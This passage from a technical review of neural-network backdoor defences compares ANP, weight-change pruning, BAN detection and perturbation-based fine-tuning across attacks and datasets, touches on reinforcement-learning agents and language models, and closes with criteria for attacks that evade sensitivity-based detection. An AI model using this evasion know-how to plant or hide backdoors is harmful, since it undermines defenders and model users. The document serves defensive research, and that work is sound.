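Removing the first 23 neurons left the backdoor largely intact, and removing another 18 almost eliminated it. The neurons seem able to substitute for one another until too few remain. A test that removes one neuron at a time could therefore miss most of them.

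The adversarial step was as important here as in ANP. When Li and colleagues trained masks on the original network without unlearning it first, the ASR stayed between 90.61% and 100% for all five attacks. Extending unlearning from ten to fifteen passes through the clean images did not lower the ASR further, but it substantially reduced clean accuracy for four of five attacks. This resembles the effect of an overly thorough search at a large budget.

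The method lowers clean accuracy more when fewer training images are poisoned. With 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, it still reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to 5.29%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.67% to 84.80%. With 250, clean accuracy fell to 56.32%. Li and colleagues suggest that backdoor neurons are harder to separate from ordinary ones when the poisoning rate is low.

### Weight changes during unlearning

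Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, also unlearn clean images but skip the recovery step. They measure how far each neuron's weights move,

NWC = Σᵢ |θᵢ(after) − θᵢ(before)|,

where NWC stands for neuron weight change and the sum runs over the neuron's weights. They then did the same while unlearning triggered images, which only someone who knows the trigger can do. In plots for four attacks, the neurons that changed most in one case also tended to change most in the other.

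This conflicts with Li and colleagues' view that unlearning clean images mainly changes ordinary neurons and largely spares the backdoor. They therefore tried removing the neurons that had changed least. The ASR fell below 8% for five attacks, but clean accuracy dropped to between 12% and 41%, so the low ASR may simply reflect a badly damaged network.

Lin and colleagues have the stronger evidence, although their correlation alone is not conclusive. Some neurons may receive large updates regardless of what the network is unlearning, which would produce a correlation even without a special link to the backdoor. A more specific test compared several rankings with TAC, which measures the real trigger's effect on each neuron. Weight change matched the TAC ranking better than the masks from ANP and reconstructive neuron pruning did, whatever share of neurons was selected.

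Lin and colleagues' explanation for the correlation is less convincing. In the last convolutional layer, unlearning clean images mostly increased the neurons' activity on triggered images and barely changed it on clean ones. They argue that this increase overwhelms the features needed for ordinary classification. But clean accuracy is measured only on clean images, so activity on triggered images cannot lower it. The errors on clean images must come from the small activity changes on those images or from the final classifier. At least in that layer, the measurements give little support to the idea that the weight changes work by strongly activating dormant neurons on clean images.

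The repair selects the 15% of neurons with the largest weight change. Of all the weights in these neurons, it takes the 70% that changed most and sets them to zero in the original network. It then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on large gradients. With 2,500 clean images, this lowered the average ASR over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.29% to 2.18% and raised average clean accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70%. In the same comparison, ANP left an average ASR of 36.53%.

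The figures before fine-tuning are more relevant to the role of the selected neurons. For four attacks, setting the chosen weights to zero reduced the ASR to 0% but lowered clean accuracy to between 80.94% and 83.10%. When Lin and colleagues removed whole neurons until the ASR was at most 0.05%, clean accuracy fell further, to between 69.53% and 76.41%. ANP's results did not meet such a strict ASR target, but the loss of accuracy shows that many of the selected neurons also helped classify clean inputs. Fine-tuning restored the accuracy but raised the ASR slightly, to between 1.69% and 7.6% without the gradient penalty and at most 2.64% with it.

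*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that backdoor neurons change most when a network unlearns clean images. Its method resets neurons with unusually large weight changes and then retrains the network. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that existing pruning methods are still weak at accurately identifying the parameters responsible for a backdoor. Its method learns to find parameters that are important to both the backdoor and the main task. Simply keeping or removing a neuron cannot separate these two roles.

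## Detecting a backdoored model by perturbing its neurons

Pruning lowers clean accuracy, so a defender who prunes a model that never had a backdoor loses accuracy without any benefit. Xu and colleagues developed BAN, which uses the sensitivity of backdoor neurons to test whether a model has a backdoor before a defender tries to repair it. The test requires the model's weights and a few hundred clean images, but no knowledge of the trigger, the target class or the training data.

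Most of the detectors compared with BAN use trigger inversion, reconstructing the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, which introduced the approach, searches for a small patch for each class that makes the model assign clean images to that class. It treats a class with an unusually small patch as suspicious. BAN does not reconstruct a trigger or search class by class.

### How the test works

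On CIFAR-10, BAN uses 500 clean images that were not part of the training data. It has three steps:

1. Search for an adversarial neuron perturbation, as Wu and Wang did, with a budget of ε = 0.3 and 30 steps.
2. Learn a mask that divides the unperturbed network's last features into those needed for the right answer and the rest.
3. Run the clean images through the perturbed network, keep only the rest of the features, and count the predictions for each class. If they gather on one class, BAN reports a backdoor with that class as its target.

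The features are the values that enter the final classifier. In the ResNet-18 networks there are 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 of them for each image. Let g(x) be the features of image x and c the classifier. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each feature and solves

min over m of [ L(c(m⊙g(x)), y) − L(c((1−m)⊙g(x)), y) + λ|m| ].

The first term favours masks that keep enough features to classify the images correctly. The minus sign makes the second term favour masks whose leftover features give wrong answers. The last term penalises large masks.

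Without this penalty, the mask tends to fill with ones, which sets all the leftover features to zero. The classifier then has only its constant terms and assigns every image to the same class. BAN would mistake this for a backdoor in any model, so the penalty's weight λ is important. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask values summed to 7,898 with λ = 0.7 and 597 with λ = 0.8. BAN uses 0.75. Xu and colleagues chose λ based on the mask's size, which doesn't require knowing whether the model has a backdoor, but they don't report detection rates for other values.

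### Why perturbation alone was not enough

Xu and colleagues added the mask because the perturbation alone gave unreliable results. It pushed clean images towards the target class, but the outcome varied greatly when they repeated the search on the same model. They suspect the random starting points were the cause, but they did not test this and give no figures for the variation.

Their settings make the suspicion plausible. If each of the 30 steps moves a factor by the full step size of ε/30, the factor can travel at most ε, half the width of the allowed interval. With ε = 0.3, a factor that starts at −0.2 can reach 0.1 but not 0.3. The final perturbation therefore depends on where the search began. A longer search might reduce the variation, and so might running several searches and keeping the most harmful result.

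Wu and Wang averaged their class proportions over five runs, and an average can show a clear trend even when single runs do not. Their result is still good evidence that backdoored networks tend to misclassify inputs as the target class when their neurons are perturbed. But one search on one model is weak evidence about whether that model has a backdoor, and a search that finds no concentration of errors in one class doesn't show that the model is clean.

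In the BAN paper, Xu and colleagues assume that perturbing ordinary neurons spreads the errors evenly over the classes, but the predictions of Wu and Wang's clean network also shifted towards one class. The test therefore needs a threshold for how concentrated the errors must be to count as suspicious, and Xu and colleagues don't state one.

Adding the mask made clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart. In the published plots, it barely changed the accuracy of perturbed clean networks but greatly lowered the accuracy of perturbed backdoored ones. How it lowered their accuracy seems to depend on the attack. The table covers five attacks, including WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and Bpp, which reduces the number of colour levels. The shares are the mask's total divided by 8,192.

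| Attack | Share of features in the mask | Loss on clean images with the leftover features |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 28% | 0.26 |
| Blended image | 25% | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 90% | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 96% | 2.25 |
| Bpp | 87% | 2.80 |

A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. For the BadNets and blended-image attacks, the loss using the leftover features is far below this, so those features still classify clean images well and the mask has hardly isolated the backdoor. BAN still detected 59 of 60 BadNets networks, which is probably its best evidence that the perturbation itself reveals backdoors.

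With the other attacks, the mask leaves only 4% to 13% of the features. Predictions may then fall into one class partly because the classifier has so little information left. Xu and colleagues don't report detection rates for the perturbation or the mask alone, so BAN's overall success doesn't measure the sensitivity by itself.

The mask also isolates the backdoor better when the attacker poisons more of the training data. For BadNets, the loss on the leftover features rose from 0.17 at a poisoning rate of 1% to 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose a low rate, and the paper has no detection rates for BadNets at poisoning rates below 5%.

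### Detection rates

The main experiment used 360 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each of the three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121) had 20 clean networks and 20 backdoored with each of the five attacks. The strongest competing method was an improved version of BTI-DBF, which learns a similar mask and then trains a generator to reconstruct the trigger. The table shows how many networks each method classified as backdoored.

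| Networks | BAN, ResNet-18 (of 20) | BAN, VGG-16 (of 20) | BAN, DenseNet-121 (of 20) | BAN, total (of 60) | Improved BTI-DBF (of 60) | Neural Cleanse (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 20 | 19 | 20 | 59 | 53 | 56 |
| Blended image | 18 | 17 | 20 | 55 | 55 | 59 |
| WaNet | 20 | 20 | 19 | 59 | 48 | 34 |
| Input-aware | 20 | 20 | 19 | 59 | 54 | 0 |
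| Bpp | 20 | 18 | 20 | 58 | 50 | 9 |

BAN classified 97.22% of the networks correctly, and the improved BTI-DBF classified 86.39% correctly. Almost all of this gap comes from VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. On ResNet-18, BAN misclassified two of 120 networks and the improved BTI-DBF misclassified four. Xu and colleagues made the improved version themselves by adding the penalty on mask size. The original BTI-DBF detected only five of the 20 BadNets networks on ResNet-18 and none of the 20 backdoored with a blended image.

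BAN did worst on the blended-image attack, where it detected 90% of the ResNet-18 networks and 85% of the VGG-16 networks. Neural Cleanse, a much older method, did better on this attack but missed every input-aware backdoor.

It is encouraging that none of the 60 clean networks set off a false alarm, but with so few networks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. If one downloaded model in a thousand had a backdoor, a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms for every real one. The experiment also didn't include clean networks deliberately trained in different ways.

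On two larger datasets, Tiny-ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, BAN classified all 60 networks correctly, including 20 clean ones. These tests covered only WaNet and the input-aware attack, and Xu and colleagues lowered the budget to 0.2 and 0.1 because the images were larger. BAN also detected all 80 backdoored traffic-sign networks. On the ImageNet subset, BAN took about 19 minutes per network, while BTI-DBF took 97.

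The remaining tests were smaller. BAN detected 18 of 20 networks with the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues. Xu and colleagues report detecting every backdoored Swin transformer, a newer kind of image model, but don't give the number tested. In a test on a small fully connected network with a BadNets backdoor, BAN's procedure made the network assign 3,607 of 5,000 clean images (72%) to the target class, compared with 419 (8%) for a counterpart without a backdoor. Both networks were poor classifiers, though, with about 50% accuracy on clean images.

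For all-to-all backdoors, Xu and colleagues propose examining the predictions separately for each true class. They tested their repair method on such backdoors but published no detection rates.

### Attacks that hide the backdoor's features

Some attacks are designed to make triggered and clean images look alike in the network's last layers. Xu and colleagues tested BAN on two of these attacks and detected all 20 backdoored networks for each. One of the two, SSDT, uses a trigger that varies from image to image and works only on images from a chosen class.

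The text describes the other attack as Adap-Blend, which uses only half of the trigger image's pieces during poisoning and the whole trigger afterwards, but the results table labels it Adap-Patch. The table's label is probably a mistake, because the listed settings, with a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger, are for Adap-Blend.

These networks may also have been easier to detect than the attack's designers intended. Before repair, the backdoor had an ASR of 99.75%. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports only 53.9% for Adap-Blend and 30.1% for Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and a poisoning rate of 5%, the rate listed for BAN's test. The two groups must have set up the attack differently.

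Xu and colleagues write that other methods fail against these attacks, but in their table the improved BTI-DBF also detected all 40 networks. More importantly, the attacks were designed to defeat defences that look for unusual features, not to reduce the network's sensitivity to weight changes, so they are not adaptive attacks on BAN. Attacks such as Grond, which target weight-based defences, are a harder test.

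### Fine-tuning under perturbation

Once BAN has detected a backdoor, the defender can use the same perturbation to remove it. Xu and colleagues fine-tune the weights and biases to minimise

L(w, b) + λ₂·L((1+δ)⊙w, (1+ξ)⊙b),

with λ₂ = 0.5, on 2,500 clean images for CIFAR-10. ANP balances the same two losses but only removes neurons, whereas this method can adjust every weight.

Ordinary fine-tuning has little effect on neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because they contribute almost nothing to the loss. The perturbation activates some of them and shifts the network's predictions on clean images towards the target class. Training the perturbed network to label these images correctly then weakens that response. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on ResNet-18.

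| Attack | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning under perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 1.97% |
| Blended image | 100% | 99.99% | 4.10% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.91% |
| Input-aware | 97.88% | 0.46% | 1.48% |
| Bpp | 99.93% | 4.46% | 2.58% |
| Average | 99.32% | 38.76% | 2.21% |

The large difference in the averages comes from BadNets and the blended image. Plain fine-tuning removed the other three backdoors almost as well, and it used a low learning rate. Wu and Wang used a higher rate and removed most backdoors, but lost about seven points of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning under perturbation lost only 1.4 points on average, so its main advantage may be that it removes hard-to-remove backdoors with less loss of accuracy.

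Results were similar for ten BadNets networks with different target classes, with ASRs between 0.58% and 3.29% after repair. For three all-to-all backdoors, the method reduced the average ASR from 89.05% to 1.21%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 7.78%. The method was less effective on the Swin transformer, where the blended-image backdoor still had an ASR of 26.20% after repair.

On the larger datasets, the perturbation added little because plain fine-tuning already reduced the ASR to below 2% for every attack tested. Fine-tuning under perturbation still lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 8.5 points.

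Xu and colleagues also compared their method with ANP at its default settings. ANP left an ASR of 97.24% against the blended-image attack, although Wu and Wang had reported 0.46% for a similar attack. ANP preserved clean accuracy better than their method, by about 0.9 points on average.

### Later tests of BAN

Independent evidence on BAN is scarce. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, which shares two authors with the BAN paper, tested BAN and two other defences against four attacks. The defences could reduce the original trigger's attack success rate to the level of random guessing.

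The same study then searched for other changes to the image that still produced the target class after repair. These alternative triggers could succeed on more than 90% of images. That figure summarises results across the defences, so the result for BAN alone may differ. Clean networks are also vulnerable to such changes, so a high success rate doesn't by itself show that the backdoor survived. The researchers therefore measured how the original trigger shifts the network's features and looked for changes that shift them in the same direction. Their results suggest that fine-tuning can block the known trigger but leave much of the backdoor's internal response in place.

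Tajalli and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on BAN, included it among ten defences they tested on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. They found that no defence fully showed how well an attack was hidden, and that results depended on both the defence and the attack. A larger detection benchmark, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), covers 12 architectures and compares its own detector with seven others, not including BAN.

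## How far the finding holds across attacks, models and tasks

Researchers have rarely measured sensitivity directly, by perturbing a backdoored network and a similar clean one and comparing their errors. Wu and Wang did so for three attacks on one architecture, and the tests of BAN added a few more attacks and architectures. Most of the evidence on other attacks and models is indirect and comes from experiments with ANP, the pruning method that uses sensitivity to find backdoor neurons.

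### What ANP's success or failure shows

ANP can fail on a backdoor even if the backdoor's neurons are sensitive. The search may miss silent neurons or flag too many harmless ones, and its settings may not suit the network. The network may also need some of the backdoor's neurons for ordinary images, and ANP tends to keep these because removing them would raise the clean loss.

ANP can also succeed for reasons unrelated to sensitivity, such as general damage to the network. It also never compares the network with a clean one. A backdoored network could withstand perturbation as well as a clean network and still lose its backdoor to ANP, if the backdoor's neurons were its most sensitive. ANP's results are therefore better evidence about which neurons are sensitive than about whether backdoored networks fail sooner than clean ones.

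### Twelve attacks on ResNet-18

In the widest single test, Xu and Koffas tested ANP against twelve attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used Wu and Wang's code with its default settings and 500 clean images. The attacks that poison training data used a default poisoning rate of 5%.

| Attack | How it works | ASR before | ASR after | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
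| Blended image | Faint random noise over the whole image | 100% | 0.33% | −0.85 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 99.37% | 0.49% | −2.52 |
| SSDT | Varying trigger that works only on images from a chosen class | 90.30% | 0.60% | +0.18 |
| Input-aware | Different trigger for each image | 97.10% | 0.71% | −0.04 |
| BadNets | Small patch | 100% | 1.06% | −1.53 |
| Bpp | Fewer colour levels | 99.93% | 2.97% | −1.23 |
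| DFST | Training that keeps the model from relying on simple features of the trigger | 100% | 3.72% | −0.59 |
| DFBA | Direct edit of one neuron in every layer except the last | 100% | 9.55% | −0.03 |
| Label-consistent | Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 100% | 24.43% | −3.29 |
| AdvDoor | Pattern optimised to push any image towards the target class | 100% | 28.83% | −2.51 |
| Narcissus | Clean-label attack with a pattern optimised to carry features of the target class | 99.64% | 49.18% | −3.82 |
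| Adap-Blend | Weakened trigger during training, with some triggered images correctly labelled | 99.67% | 67.73% | −6.26 |

How well ANP did depends on the ASR threshold used to define failure. Xu and Koffas count an attack as resisting a defence if its ASR stays above 60%, and only Adap-Blend does so here. Peng and colleagues count a defence as successful only if the ASR is below 15%, and by that standard ANP failed against four of the twelve attacks.

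The finding also extends to DFBA, in which the attacker writes the backdoor into the weights as a path of single neurons, without training the network on poisoned data. ANP still removed most of the backdoor's effect, with almost no loss of accuracy. Reconstructive neuron pruning and a pruning method by Zheng and colleagues left the same clean accuracy as ANP, 88.96%. Perhaps all three methods removed little apart from the attacker's path.

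ANP usually reduced clean accuracy more where it left more of the backdoor. The drop averaged 4.0 points for the four attacks at the bottom of the table and 0.8 points for the other eight. In those four networks, ANP removed neurons that mattered for ordinary images and missed some that mattered for the backdoor, so sensitivity was a poor guide to the backdoor's location at the default settings.

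At least some of those networks had distinct backdoor neurons, but ANP didn't find enough of them. In their earlier pruning experiment with the real trigger, Xu and Koffas removed the backdoors of ten baseline attacks without much loss of accuracy. Only two of the twelve attacks are missing from that experiment, so it included at least two of the four that ANP handled worst.

The table has one figure per attack and no measure of how much the results vary. Wu and Wang's results sometimes varied by many points between runs, so the difference between 24% and 29% could easily be chance. The gap between BadNets and Adap-Blend is too large to plausibly be chance.

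### Triggers that resemble the target class

These results may mean that sensitivity weakens when the trigger resembles natural features of the target class. If a trigger contains patterns typical of birds, the network can detect it partly with neurons it already uses to recognise birds. These neurons are active on clean images and help classify them, so pruning them would reduce accuracy. AdvDoor and Narcissus use triggers of this kind.

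Other repair methods were less effective against the same two attacks on other datasets. On the GTSRB traffic signs, Xu and Koffas used FT-SAM to reduce the ASR to below 0.5% for six attacks, but it remained at 32.26% for AdvDoor and 54.55% for Narcissus. Zheng and colleagues' pruning left an ASR of 66.39% for AdvDoor and 97.60% for Narcissus, compared with less than 20% for each of the other six. Neither method relies on adversarial neuron perturbations, so these results bear on how separable the backdoor is in the weights, and only indirectly on how sensitive its neurons are.

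A simpler explanation for part of the remaining ASR is that a pattern optimised to push images towards a class may do so even in a network with no backdoor. If such a trigger fooled a clean network 20% of the time, even a perfect repair would leave an ASR of about 20%. Xu and Koffas don't list the ASR of these triggers on clean networks, so the share that comes from the backdoor is unknown.

The label-consistent attack doesn't fit this interpretation well, because its trigger is an artificial patch that doesn't resemble the target class. Wu and Wang also reduced this attack's ASR to only 3.98%. When Peng and colleagues reran ANP with 2,500 clean images, the ASR was 13.83% with 5% of the training data poisoned and 31.46% with 1% poisoned. Because the results for this one attack vary so much, the 24.43% in the table is weak evidence about clean-label attacks in general.

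### Weaker links between trigger and class

Adap-Blend suggests that ANP may instead work less well when training weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. In that attack, some training images contain the trigger but keep their correct labels.

Poisoning fewer images also gives the network less evidence for the link. Peng and colleagues compared two poisoning rates on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18. The table shows the ASR before and after ANP. SBL-BadNet is a version of BadNets built to survive later fine-tuning.

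| Attack | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.74% → 0.02% | 74.73% → 0.04% |
| SSBA (invisible trigger, different for each image) | 94.91% → 0.13% | 73.44% → 0.31% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 98.03% → 2.46% | 86.44% → 11.28% |
| Label-consistent | 98.33% → 13.83% | 75.93% → 31.46% |
| Blended image | 99.61% → 18.76% | 94.88% → 60.52% |
| SBL-BadNet | 93.48% → 51.63% | 88.64% → 81.48% |

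At the lower poisoning rate, every backdoor was weaker before repair and stronger after it, although the difference is negligible for BadNets and SSBA. This supports the dilution interpretation and agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a low poisoning rate makes backdoor neurons harder to separate from ordinary ones. But ANP lowered clean accuracy in these networks by four to nine points, much more than in Wu and Wang's experiments, so its settings may have suited the networks poorly at both rates.

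Results for even lower rates are less clear. When Peng and colleagues reduced the rate for Narcissus from 1% to 0.5%, the ASR after ANP fell from 27.01% to 16.78%, although dilution would predict a rise.

The most surprising result in the same set is that ANP lowered the ASR of SAPA, the sharpness-aware poisoning attack, only from 99.97% to 92.68% at a poisoning rate of 1%. Tan and colleagues had measured their largest gap in directional sharpness for this kind of attack. A network can apparently be very abnormal on one measure of sharpness while ANP fails to find the neurons responsible. The two groups trained different networks, so a firm conclusion would require both measurements on the same network.

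### Different results for the same attack

The blended-image attack shows how much ANP's performance varies between experiments. All the networks in the table are versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Experiment | Poisoned images | Clean images for repair | ASR after ANP | Clean accuracy after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Koffas | 5% | 500 | 0.33% | 93.57% |
| Wu and Wang, one search step | 5% | 500 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
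| Wu and Wang, ten search steps | 5% | 500 | 31.34% | 94.28% |
| Peng and colleagues | 5% | 2,500 | 18.76% | 88.95% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1% | 2,500 | 60.52% | 89.69% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 10% | 2,500 | 91.12% | 89.72% |

The poisoning rate cannot explain this pattern, because ANP did worst at the highest rate. A shortage of clean images cannot explain it either, because the ASR was higher in every experiment with 2,500 images than after Wu and Wang's one-step search with 500.

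Differences in settings are a more likely cause. Wu and Wang's two rows differ only in the number of search steps, so one setting can account for a large part of the range. The trigger image and its strength may also matter. Results differ even between studies that share researchers. The four researchers who tested twelve attacks also worked on BAN, where ANP barely weakened a blended-image backdoor.

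In a laboratory, researchers can try several settings and keep the one with the lowest ASR. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which would not have helped in this case because the network with an ASR of 31.34% after pruning had higher clean accuracy than the one with an ASR of 0.46%.

Iwahana and colleagues also found that ANP removed either almost all of an attack's effect or very little of it. On CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the ASR to below 3% for BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack but left it above 91% for the blended image, Lira and Trojan, which also uses a fixed trigger. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to below 5% for all six, so the three backdoors that survived ANP were not especially hard to remove by other means.

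### Larger datasets and deeper networks

ANP generally did worse outside CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. The table gives averages over the six attacks tested by Iwahana and colleagues.

| Dataset and network | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.71% | 49.34% | 93.73% | 89.88% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 98.95% | 59.39% | 94.23% | 84.20% |
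| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.82% | 80.92% | 62.16% | 36.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.54% | 24.96% | 92.20% | 33.81% |

The last row shows the worst repair, despite having the lowest ASR. After ANP, the ResNet-50 with the WaNet backdoor had an ASR of 0% and a clean accuracy of 12.36%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. A network that gave every image the same non-target label would also have an ASR of 0%, so this result isn't evidence that ANP found the backdoor. If a successful repair means an ASR below 15% and a loss of less than ten points of clean accuracy, ANP succeeded in only four of the 24 cases the table draws on.

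The collapse on ResNet-50 may come from too large a perturbation budget. ResNet-50 has about 26,600 channels with batch normalisation, more than five times as many as ResNet-18. If the slope of the loss for a typical neuron is the same in both networks, the earlier estimate implies that an adversarial perturbation at the same ε is about five times as harmful in ResNet-50, and far more neurons look dangerous. But typical slopes may well be smaller in a deeper network.

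In another test on ResNet-50, ANP had the opposite problem. Peng and colleagues used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and poisoned 0.5% or 1% of the images. For the blended-image attack at 0.5%, the ASR only fell from 94.32% to 93.27% and clean accuracy barely changed, from 84.44% to 84.56%, so pruning seems to have changed the network very little. ANP reliably removes BadNets on CIFAR-10, but here BadNets still had an ASR of about 94% at both rates, even though clean accuracy fell by five to six points. Of the attacks that worked well before repair, only SSBA at the 0.5% rate ended with an ASR below 15%.

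These failures don't establish that sensitivity disappears in larger networks or on larger images. The search may have been too strong on CIFAR-10, causing the collapse, and the network on ImageNet may have stayed unchanged because the masks barely moved. In Karim and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, ANP removed most of the backdoors tested on ImageNet. The networks, poisoning rates and settings all differ, and without perturbation curves for a clean and a backdoored network, it is impossible to tell whether the effect is weaker or the method was badly tuned.

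Xu and Koffas did not run ANP on their larger dataset, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but they tested other methods that look for unusual weights, using InceptionNeXt, a recent convolutional network. Zheng and colleagues' pruning left the ASR above 60% for six of eight existing attacks. FT-SAM left it above 60% for three (AdvDoor, Narcissus and SSDT), although it had reduced SSDT's ASR to 0.60% on CIFAR-10. ANP is therefore not the only method that has difficulty moving from small images to larger ones.

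### Transformers and models trained without labels

There is little evidence about transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many image systems. The main result is that BAN detected backdoored Swin transformers. This is some evidence that neuron perturbations can expose a backdoor in a transformer, but it covers only one design.

Wu and Wang's search needs correct class labels, and some models are trained without any. For example, an image encoder trained by self-supervised learning turns a picture into a list of features and has no classes until somebody trains a classifier on top. Peng and colleagues point out that ANP and similar defences therefore don't apply directly to such models.

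These encoders can carry backdoors. Peng and colleagues trained a classifier for another dataset on features from a backdoored encoder, which had learned from CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. The backdoor worked on 99.65% of triggered images. Their repair, the low-loss curve described earlier, lowered this to 4.44%. It uses the loss the encoder was originally trained with. In principle a neuron perturbation could use that loss too, but it would need a new measure of failure, such as how far the features of clean images move towards those of triggered ones.

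### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent, such as a simulated robot, and learns from the rewards its actions earn. The trigger is an altered sensor reading that makes a backdoored agent take an action the attacker chose. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the trigger lowered one backdoored agent's average score from 244 to −883, well below the −175 scored by acting at random.

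*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined sharpness alongside backdoor strength in such agents. The main part of the study covered 9,024 training runs, with 47 backdoor tasks, four attacks, seven training techniques and a baseline that used none of the techniques. The techniques are meant to help agents keep learning as their behaviour changes and their training data changes with it. One of them, SAM, favours flat regions of the loss landscape. For each technique, the attacker either planted the backdoor during the agent's original training or added it to an agent that was already trained.

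Ma and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. They estimated it by power iteration, which starts with a random direction v and repeatedly replaces it with

Hv / ‖Hv‖.

This turns v towards the direction with the strongest curvature, and vᵀHv then gives the eigenvalue. (Strictly, the method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. Away from a minimum it could be negative.)

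Under attack, the range of sharpness values was 635% wider than in ordinary training, and the range of weight sizes roughly doubled. A few extreme runs could produce these increases, because a range depends only on the lowest and highest values. A range also tends to grow with the number of runs it covers. The finding is broadly in line with the high eigenvalues of backdoored image classifiers, but it doesn't show that a typical backdoored agent is sharper than a typical clean one.

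The experiments with SAM are more informative because they change the sharpness deliberately. SAM reduced the sharpness of backdoored agents to about 2% of its previous level on average. When attackers added backdoors to already trained agents for robotic tasks, SAM raised the average ASR from 17.8% to 32.6% and the agents' performance on their normal task from 0.745 to 0.814, on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors planted during the original training, SAM left the ASR almost unchanged. These agents can therefore contain a backdoor without high sharpness.

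This result differs from that of FT-SAM, which removes backdoors from image classifiers, because the training data differ. A defender runs FT-SAM only on clean images, so nothing in the training rewards the backdoor. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, SAM was active while the agent learned from poisoned data, and it helped the agent find a flat region where both the normal task and the backdoor worked.

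A closer comparison is with the attacker Karim and colleagues simulated, who penalised sharpness while training an image classifier on poisoned data. The penalty weakened the classifier's backdoor, whereas SAM strengthened the backdoor in the finished agents. The two experiments differ in task, in how they reduce sharpness and in how well the backdoor worked beforehand. The agents' ASR was below 20% without SAM, so it had plenty of room to rise, while the classifier's backdoor already worked every time.

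Some of the other techniques hint at where the backdoor lies. Ma and colleagues found that attacks enlarged a small number of weights in an agent's second layer. Clipping all large weights in finished agents lowered the ASR by 17% on average, and periodically resetting the least active neurons weakened the backdoors slightly. Both results fit the idea that backdoors depend on a few neurons that matter little for ordinary behaviour, but clipping also lowered normal performance by 20%.

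Ma and colleagues propose monitoring sharpness during training to detect backdoors, but they did not test a detector. They note that sharpness varies considerably between tasks, which makes it hard to set a common threshold, and that its other causes are poorly understood. Most of the techniques besides SAM made the loss landscape even sharper, so a detector would have to distinguish their effect from that of a backdoor.

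The study does not measure sensitivity as Wu and Wang defined it. Its networks are also tiny, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. At that size, a direct test would take little compute. Researchers could search for the neuron perturbation that most harms an agent when no trigger is present, and check whether the agent drifts towards the attacker's chosen action.

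### Language models

The studies of language models differ more from the original experiment. Tan and colleagues measured only directional sharpness in their small language models, and Garg and colleagues changed weights to plant backdoors in text classifiers, not to reveal them. Neither study searched for the neuron perturbation that most raises a backdoored model's loss on ordinary text.

The experiment would be fairly simple to adapt to text classifiers, which have classes like image classifiers. Transformers usually normalise across the neurons for each word or word fragment, instead of across a batch of images for each neuron. Multiplying one neuron's weights and bias by 1.1 then changes its output relative to the others, so the normalisation doesn't cancel the change as it does in ResNet-18. Many transformers also use activation functions whose slope is rarely exactly zero, so a gradient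 search might find quiet neurons more easily than it would behind a ReLU.

Failure has to be measured differently in models that generate text, because the attacker may want a particular sentence, insecure code or a general change in behaviour, none of which corresponds to a single class. A perturbation that raises the loss on ordinary text might only make the model produce nonsense, which would be evidence of fragility but not of a backdoor. The equivalent of Wu and Wang's second observation would be that a perturbed backdoored model produces the attacker's chosen output on prompts without the trigger much more often than a clean model does under the same perturbation budget.

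## Attacks designed to remove the sensitivity

An attacker who knows that defenders look for sensitive neurons can try to build a backdoor without them. Three published attacks, Grond, handcrafted backdoors and sharpness-aware poisoning, have each survived at least one defence that works on a network's weights. That alone doesn't show that the attacks removed the sensitivity, because a defence can fail on a network that is still sensitive.

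### What would count as removal

Wu and Wang compared backdoored networks with clean ones, so a claim to have removed the effect needs the same comparison. Let E(ε) again be the error rate on clean images under an adversarial neuron perturbation of budget ε, and T(ε) the target class's share of those errors. An attack has removed the sensitivity if, under the same search,

E_backdoored(ε) ≤ E_clean(ε) and T_backdoored(ε) ≤ T_clean(ε)

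at every budget tested, while the trigger still works on the unperturbed network. If only the condition on E holds, a defender can still recognise the backdoor by where the errors go. If only the condition on T holds, the network still fails too soon but no longer reveals its target.

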